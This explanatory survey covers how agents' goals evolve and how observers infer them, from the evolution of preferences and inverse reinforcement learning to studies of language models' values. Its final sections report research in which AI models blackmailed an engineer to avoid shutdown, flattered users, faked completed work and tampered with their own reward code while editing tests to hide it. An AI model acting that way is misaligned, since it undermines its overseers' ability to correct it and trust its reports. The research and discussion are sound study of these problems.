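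Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, proved a general version of this. When preferences are observable, a stable outcome must be efficient, which here means that no other strategy would give both players more if they both used it, so mutual defection is not stable. A population of inequality-averse cooperators can keep selfish newcomers out. The cooperators recognise the newcomers and defect against them, so the newcomers get $4 while the cooperators get $7 from each other.

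When preferences are private, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. In the money table, that leaves only mutual defection.

Real people see something in between, and the quality of what they see may matter more than how often they see it. Suppose newcomers recognise each other with certainty, but only once in a hundred meetings, and cooperate only then. Each then gives up $1 to bring the other $4, so newcomers earn slightly more than defectors. If they relied on a faint signal instead, they would mostly help defectors by mistake, because defectors are far more numerous. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if signals are almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player who alone changes strategy does worse) remains stable, however often players receive the signals.

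Agents also have an incentive to look like cooperators and then defect. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019) models the ability to deceive as evolving together with preferences. In its model, essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under some further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. The gain in the money table is $1, so cooperation would survive only if the effective cost of deception were more than $1.

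People who can choose their partners have another defence against exploitation. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when preferences are private, those that keep their advantage combine a concern for efficiency with parochialism, a selfishness on behalf of one's own group that gives people more reason to seek out their own kind. It also finds that neither purely selfish preferences nor a pure concern for efficiency necessarily wins.

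### What if everybody did the same?

Goals other than selfishness can survive even when they are private and nobody chooses a partner, as long as people with the same preferences meet more often than chance would predict. This may happen because they are relatives, live near each other or share a religion. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency by an index of assortativity, σ. For a very rare type, σ is the probability that one of its members meets another. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own kind.

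Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from playing x against y. Alger and Weibull call someone *Homo moralis* if her payoff is

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what she would get if her partner acted as she does, which they connect with Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The number κ is her degree of morality. With κ = 0 she is selfish, and with κ = 1 she considers only what would happen if both players acted alike.

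In the money table, she gets 7 from cooperating with a cooperator and 8(1 − κ) + 4κ = 8 − 4κ from defecting. Against a defector, she gets 3(1 − κ) + 7κ = 3 + 4κ from cooperating and 4 from defecting. If κ is above 1/4, cooperation is better in both cases and is therefore her dominant strategy.

Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity. To see why, imagine a rare mutant who plays y among residents who play x. She meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so her average material payoff is

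(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y).

This is the *Homo moralis* formula with κ = σ. Residents with that degree of morality have already chosen the strategy that maximises it, so no mutant can do better. For example, if σ is 1/2, a rare cooperator among defectors averages (7 + 3)/2 = $5 while the defectors get $4. At random meetings σ is 0, and selfishness is stable. (Types that always behave exactly like the residents are an exception throughout, because selection can't tell them apart.)

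The threshold of 1/4 also came up earlier, for altruists and for embedded agents who think their partner may be a copy. An embedded agent uses much the same formula, but replaces κ with the probability it assigns to its partner being a copy. *Homo moralis* doesn't need to believe that her partner may be a copy, because she cares about the imagined case even though she knows that her choice doesn't affect her partner's.

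She also differs from an altruist. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting together earns 2 each, hunting alone earns −2 and foraging earns 1. An altruist who knows that her partner will forage never hunts, because hunting would hurt her without helping her partner. Someone with κ above 3/4 hunts even then.

Such preferences can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose two players each get $1 if they choose different colours and nothing if they choose the same one. With κ = 1, a player's utility is 0 from choosing either red or blue, but 1/2 from tossing a coin, since two players who both toss coins will differ half the time. She is indifferent between the colours but prefers a gamble between them, which violates independence. Selection can therefore favour goals that don't fit game theory's usual definition of a payoff.

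The results for private preferences also assume a large population. In a small one, a mutant can benefit from never meeting herself. Suppose ten people play a version of the ultimatum game over $2, once as proposer and once as responder, and every proposer offers 10 cents. Nine accept and one refuses. The one who refuses earns $1.90 as proposer, because everyone she meets accepts, and nothing as responder. The others earn 10 cents as responders, but as proposers they have a one-in-nine chance of meeting her and earning nothing, so they average about $1.79. With a hundred people, they would average about $1.98, more than her $1.90. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler found this effect, which Alger and Weibull discuss in their survey.

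### Evolving rewards for learning agents

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested similar ideas with learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Five agents from a population of 50 played at a time. Each agent learned from its environment reward plus the output of a small neural network, whose inputs were the recent rewards of all five players. Wang and colleagues let the network's weights mutate and copied the more successful ones, rather than choosing guilt or envy by hand. The reward networks evolved more slowly than the agents learned.

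They compared several schemes:

| Reward network | Who plays together | Selected for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Own reward | Total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent | Random | Own reward | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Agents with similar records of cooperation | Own reward | No better than random groups |
| One per agent | Agents with similar records of cooperation | Own reward | Very high totals in both games |
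| One shared by all five players | Random | Group's total reward | About as good as the scheme above |

In Harvest, agents get a total of 400 if they all grab apples as fast as they can. An agent's "record of cooperation" was the time it had recently spent cleaning or, in Harvest, how far its reward had fallen below the group's average.

The second row matches what the theory predicts for random meetings. An agent whose network made it clean the river helped its rivals as much as itself, so the networks evolved to be selfish. The shared network succeeded with random groups because all the agents in a group used the same reward network, so agents with a selfish network could never exploit agents with a generous one. This is like setting σ to 1. The agents' policies still competed on their own rewards.

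The shared networks did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed aversion to inequality, but they evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to be rewarded when other agents were. The Harvest networks had two large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because agents there also had to stop others from taking too much. A designer who copied the Cleanup reward into Harvest might therefore get worse results.

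Both successful schemes need somebody in charge. One needs someone to keep an honest record of how cooperative each agent has been, and the other needs a developer who can install the same reward in all five agents. Competing owners might not agree to either. Wang and colleagues also let every agent see the others' rewards exactly.

### Choosing the agents as well as their goals

Researchers in AI and economics usually take agents' identities, preferences and beliefs as given. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people who build AI systems must specify where one agent ends and another begins, what each agent maximises, and to some extent how it forms beliefs.

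How decisions are divided among agents can matter as much as the agents' goals. Suppose the two firms in the market for identical products hand their decisions to one program that maximises their joint profit. It will make 6 units in total and sell each for 6 above cost, so the firms can earn 18 each instead of 16. A designer could get the same result with two programs by rewarding each for the joint profit. In both cases, customers pay more than they would if the programs competed, so goals that make agents cooperate with each other may be bad for everyone else.

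Some researchers have started to train language models to act on utility functions like these. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-4o on example choices in sequential prisoner's dilemmas, where one player moves first. These are the choices that would maximise either a selfish utility function or a *Homo moralis* one, so the training data come from an explicit formula instead of from people's opinions about how the model should behave.

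But the model learns only from the choices, not from the formula. In the money table, κ = 0.3 and κ = 0.9 both make cooperation dominant, so a model couldn't learn the difference from that game alone. If cooperating brought the partner only $2 instead of $4, the threshold would rise to 1/2, and the two degrees of morality would lead to different choices. A designer who wants a model to have a particular κ therefore has to vary the amounts of money, and even then the model may learn some other rule that gives the same answers in every example.

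## Can an agent's goal be read from its behaviour or from its training reward?

If goals belong to agents, observers have to find out what those goals are. They can watch what the agent does or, if somebody trained it, look up what the training rewarded. Either kind of evidence is usually consistent with several different goals.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal, and there are many. They always include a reward of zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, because every policy is equally good under that reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the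 zero reward, but it is only a rule of thumb, because an agent may care very little about what it is doing.

### Changing the choices on offer

Suppose a woman always cooperates in the game shown in the money table. Her payoff could be her own dollars plus w times her partner's, where w could be 0.3 or 3, because every value above 1/4 predicts the same choices. She could also be *Homo moralis* with κ above 1/4, or a selfish player who thinks her partner is probably a copy of her.

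We can narrow down w by changing the amounts. If cooperating costs her $1 and brings her partner $B, she cooperates when w is above 1/B. If she cooperates when B is 4 and defects when B is 2, her w is between 1/4 and 1/2. An experimenter who knows that w is between 0 and 1 can keep choosing B so that 1/B is in the middle of the remaining range. Each of her choices then halves the range, so ten choices are enough to find w to within a thousandth.

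*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a similar result for reward functions defined on d states. A researcher who can observe the agent in any environment they choose needs only about log(d/ε) environments to find the reward to within ε. The paper calls the ambiguity that such observations remove "experimental" and the rest "representational". It considers the representational kind superficial, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change the agent's preferences.

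### Rewards now and rewards later

An agent that acts over many steps may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the later rewards it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study how an observer can separate the two. Their agents choose noisily, with the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/λ). Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets the amount of noise. The noise helps the observer because the frequency of a choice shows how strongly the agent prefers it.

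For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of x now or wait one step for a reward of y, everything else is worth 0, and λ is 1. The logarithm of the odds that it waits is then γy − x. If γ is 0.9 and the agent waits 88 per cent of the time, then 0.9y − x is about 2. Rewards of x = 7 and y = 10 fit this behaviour, but so do x = −2 and y = 0. If we later offer the agent a choice between x and nothing, it will nearly always accept x if x is 7, and usually refuse if x is −2.

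Suppose a second agent has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, and waits only 12 per cent of the time. This gives 0.5y − x = −2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4y = 4, so y is 10 and x is 7.

In general, Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward function produces both:

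f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′).

The observer knows the policy π but not v, the values of the squares. On the nine-square floor with four actions per square, there are 36 rewards to find. The policy provides only 27 independent numbers, because the four probabilities on each square must add up to 1. The other nine numbers needed are the values of the squares.

An observer can infer a reward, up to an added constant, from the behaviour of two agents that share it but have different discount factors or surroundings, as long as their situations differ in the right way. The observer must know each agent's discount factor and how noisy its choices are. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three agents, and to two that differ only in their discount factors. A different discount factor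 doesn't always help. If an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, its choices can't show which room it prefers.

### Goals or mistakes?

These methods assume that the agent pursues its reward well, apart from random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how they go wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into a policy. Any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

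The woman who always cooperates might be a competent altruist, or she might want to hurt her partner and be so bad at it that she always picks the worst action for that purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann show that our usual preference for simpler explanations doesn't help us choose between the two. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The malicious explanation needs only two extra minus signs, one in front of the reward and one in front of the planner.

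Even simpler explanations may be useless. Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour can be used to generate it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. These three pairs come close to that minimum:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
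| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it must describe her mistakes in detail, though Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language that makes the right answer very short, but they would need to know the answer first.

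The problem remains even if we know exactly what the person would do in every situation. Asking her may not settle it either, since people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Yet people often agree about each other's goals. When a beginner loses at chess, for example, people usually assume the beginner was trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are reasonable and which mistakes are understandable, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation alone. Inverse reinforcement learning also requires such assumptions. One is the noisy choice rule, and if that rule misdescribes how the agent chooses, the inferred goal may be wrong.

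### Altruism from group behaviour

An agent in a group may do something because it likes the result or because another member likes the result. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate these motives by observing the same agents in different groups.

Suppose Anna controls the heating in a room she shares. When she is with Ben, she turns it on 88 per cent of the time. By the noisy choice rule with λ = 1, heating is then worth 2 to her. She might like warmth herself, or she might care only about Ben, who values it at 2. But when she is with Cara, who values warmth at −4, Anna turns the heating on only 27 per cent of the time, so it is worth −1 to her. If r is her own reward for warmth and w is her altruism, then

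r + 2w = 2 and r − 4w = −1.

So w is 0.5 and r is 1. Anna likes warmth, and she also cares about her companions.

In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, the reward of agent i in a group of n is

own intrinsic reward + [wᵢ/(n − 1)] × (sum of the others' intrinsic rewards).

An agent with w = 0 is selfish, one with w = 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and one with a negative w is hostile. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic towards all the others. In their theoretical analysis, they also assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent follows the noisy choice rule given what the others do.

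If we observe only one group, the agents' intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous even if we already know how altruistic each agent is. For example, adding a potential-based bonus to these rewards wouldn't change anyone's behaviour. But if there are n + 1 agents, and we see each of them in two groups whose other members behave differently enough, we can find every agent's w exactly and its intrinsic reward up to a constant.

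To apply this to limited data, Villin and Dimitrakakis first estimate the agents' policies, then look for rewards that would make each policy close to a noisy best response to the others. They tested the method on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, drawing the players from a pool of four. The table shows the error in the estimated altruism, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The total amount of data was the same in every case.

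| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies close to noisy best responses | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Exact quantal response equilibrium | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL, an earlier method | not tested | 3.313 |

The method that assumes an exact equilibrium did well even with one group, probably because the simulated agents were playing that equilibrium. It was less reliable in four-player games.

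Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen where two of three slightly hostile chefs work each shift. They inferred the chefs' intrinsic rewards, then replaced one chef with a program whose altruism toward its partner could be set to any degree. When the rewards were inferred from data on all three pairs, the program had nearly the same effect on its partner as a program given the true rewards. When the rewards were inferred by MAMQL, making the program more altruistic didn't help the partner and sometimes hurt, because the inferred rewards didn't match what the partner wanted.

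These agents all followed the formula that the method assumes, but real people may not. The assumption that everyone knows what the others want is also strong, since people in Healy's experiment often guessed each other's preferences wrongly.

### Does the system have a goal at all?

An observer can fit a reward to anything that has an output, including things most people would say have no goals. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference that the observer has to choose. They start from a common definition, under which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal.

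Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. We can count a stick as part of the person using it, or not. A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if we count any change in output, but not if we count only changes to the policy itself. We can say that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of staying at 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of that principle arbitrary.

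"Arbitrary" seems too strong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat a system as having goals when this is useful, and we can test whether it is. If we open a window in winter, a working thermostat turns the heating up. If we light a fire, it turns the heating down. We can predict both responses by assuming its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. A thermostat stuck on one setting does the same thing in both cases, so once we know it is stuck, assuming it has a goal doesn't help us predict what it will do. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might be a good way to choose a frame.

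Hamidi and Deacon's chemical system suggests a different reply, because it either persists or falls apart regardless of who observes it. Abel and colleagues could answer that somebody still has to decide which molecules belong to the system, but that decision doesn't determine whether the system persists. Similarly, once we have chosen to describe Anna by an intrinsic reward and an altruism weight, her behaviour with Ben and Cara determines the weight.

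### What training rewards and what the policy pursues

We can often read an artificial agent's training reward directly from the code. This shows what the training reinforced, which need not be what the agent pursues. Training makes the behaviour that led to reward more likely, but it doesn't have to give the policy any representation of the reward function. That is why the robot on the nine-square floor could learn to head for the corner instead of the door. While the door stays in the corner, both goals earn the same reward, so which one the robot learns depends on things like which is easier for the network to learn.

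In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin at the far right of each level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Somebody who watched only the training levels could not have told whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level.

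What the agent tries during training also matters. Lang and colleagues give the example in their dialogue of cocaine, which may be very rewarding but can't reinforce anything in someone who never takes it. They also discuss whether a program that had to be nice to win would stay nice once it was powerful enough to win without other players' help. Training reinforces niceness equally whether the program values it for its own sake or as a means of winning, so we can't tell from the training reward whether the program would stay nice.

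### The goals of language models

Researchers have tried to read language models' goals from their stated choices. Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits models' preferences between outcomes and computes the utilities that best explain them. A good fit is informative because some patterns of choice fit no utilities. Suppose a model prefers A to B 88 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time. These rates are log-odds of about 2 and 1, so under the noisy choice rule the model should prefer A to C with log-odds of about 3, or 95 per cent of the time. If it picked C half the time, no utilities would fit all three rates. *Utility Engineering* concludes that language models have "coherent, emergent value systems" that go beyond repeating biases in their training data.

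Critics question whether such methods give stable answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that language models expressed considerably different cultural values when the format of the question changed. Even stable answers would not show that a model acts on the same preferences when doing a task.

The answers may also belong to a character that the model is playing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic, in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. After some of the training described below, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

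Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of training the misbehaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these examples with reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
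| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models did about equally well on this test, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The other model, trained on situations like those in the test, had learned to behave well mainly in such situations. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether a model has learned to behave well in general or mainly in situations like the test's. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

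In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside language models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

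How far such training generalises may depend on the model and the data. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness. They confirmed that the open model GPT-OSS-20B improved on tests unlike its training, but found that other models improved much less. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that the newer ones had less room to improve.

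A model's written reasoning is also evidence about its goals, but it is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore working more on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

### Models that pursue the reward itself

The policies in the examples so far learned to pursue something other than reward. But the goal "get as much reward as possible" also fits everything that training reinforces, and a language model has read about training and may be able to work out how it is scored. To find out whether it pursues reward, we have to test it where doing the task and getting the most reward require different behaviour.

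In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks where it could earn reward dishonestly, first by flattering users and later by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it a task it had never been trained on, where it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model without the earlier training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts.

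Training can therefore produce a model that sometimes pursues the reward itself. But the 45 cases were only about 0.14 per cent of attempts, so this model was not a "reward optimizer", which would reliably choose reward over the task. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards.

The 45 cases also fit more than one goal. The model may have wanted a higher reward, or it may have learned a habit of editing any file that prevents it from getting a good score. To distinguish these, researchers could tell the model that training no longer uses the reward file. A model that wanted reward would then have no reason to edit the file, but a model with the habit might edit it anyway.
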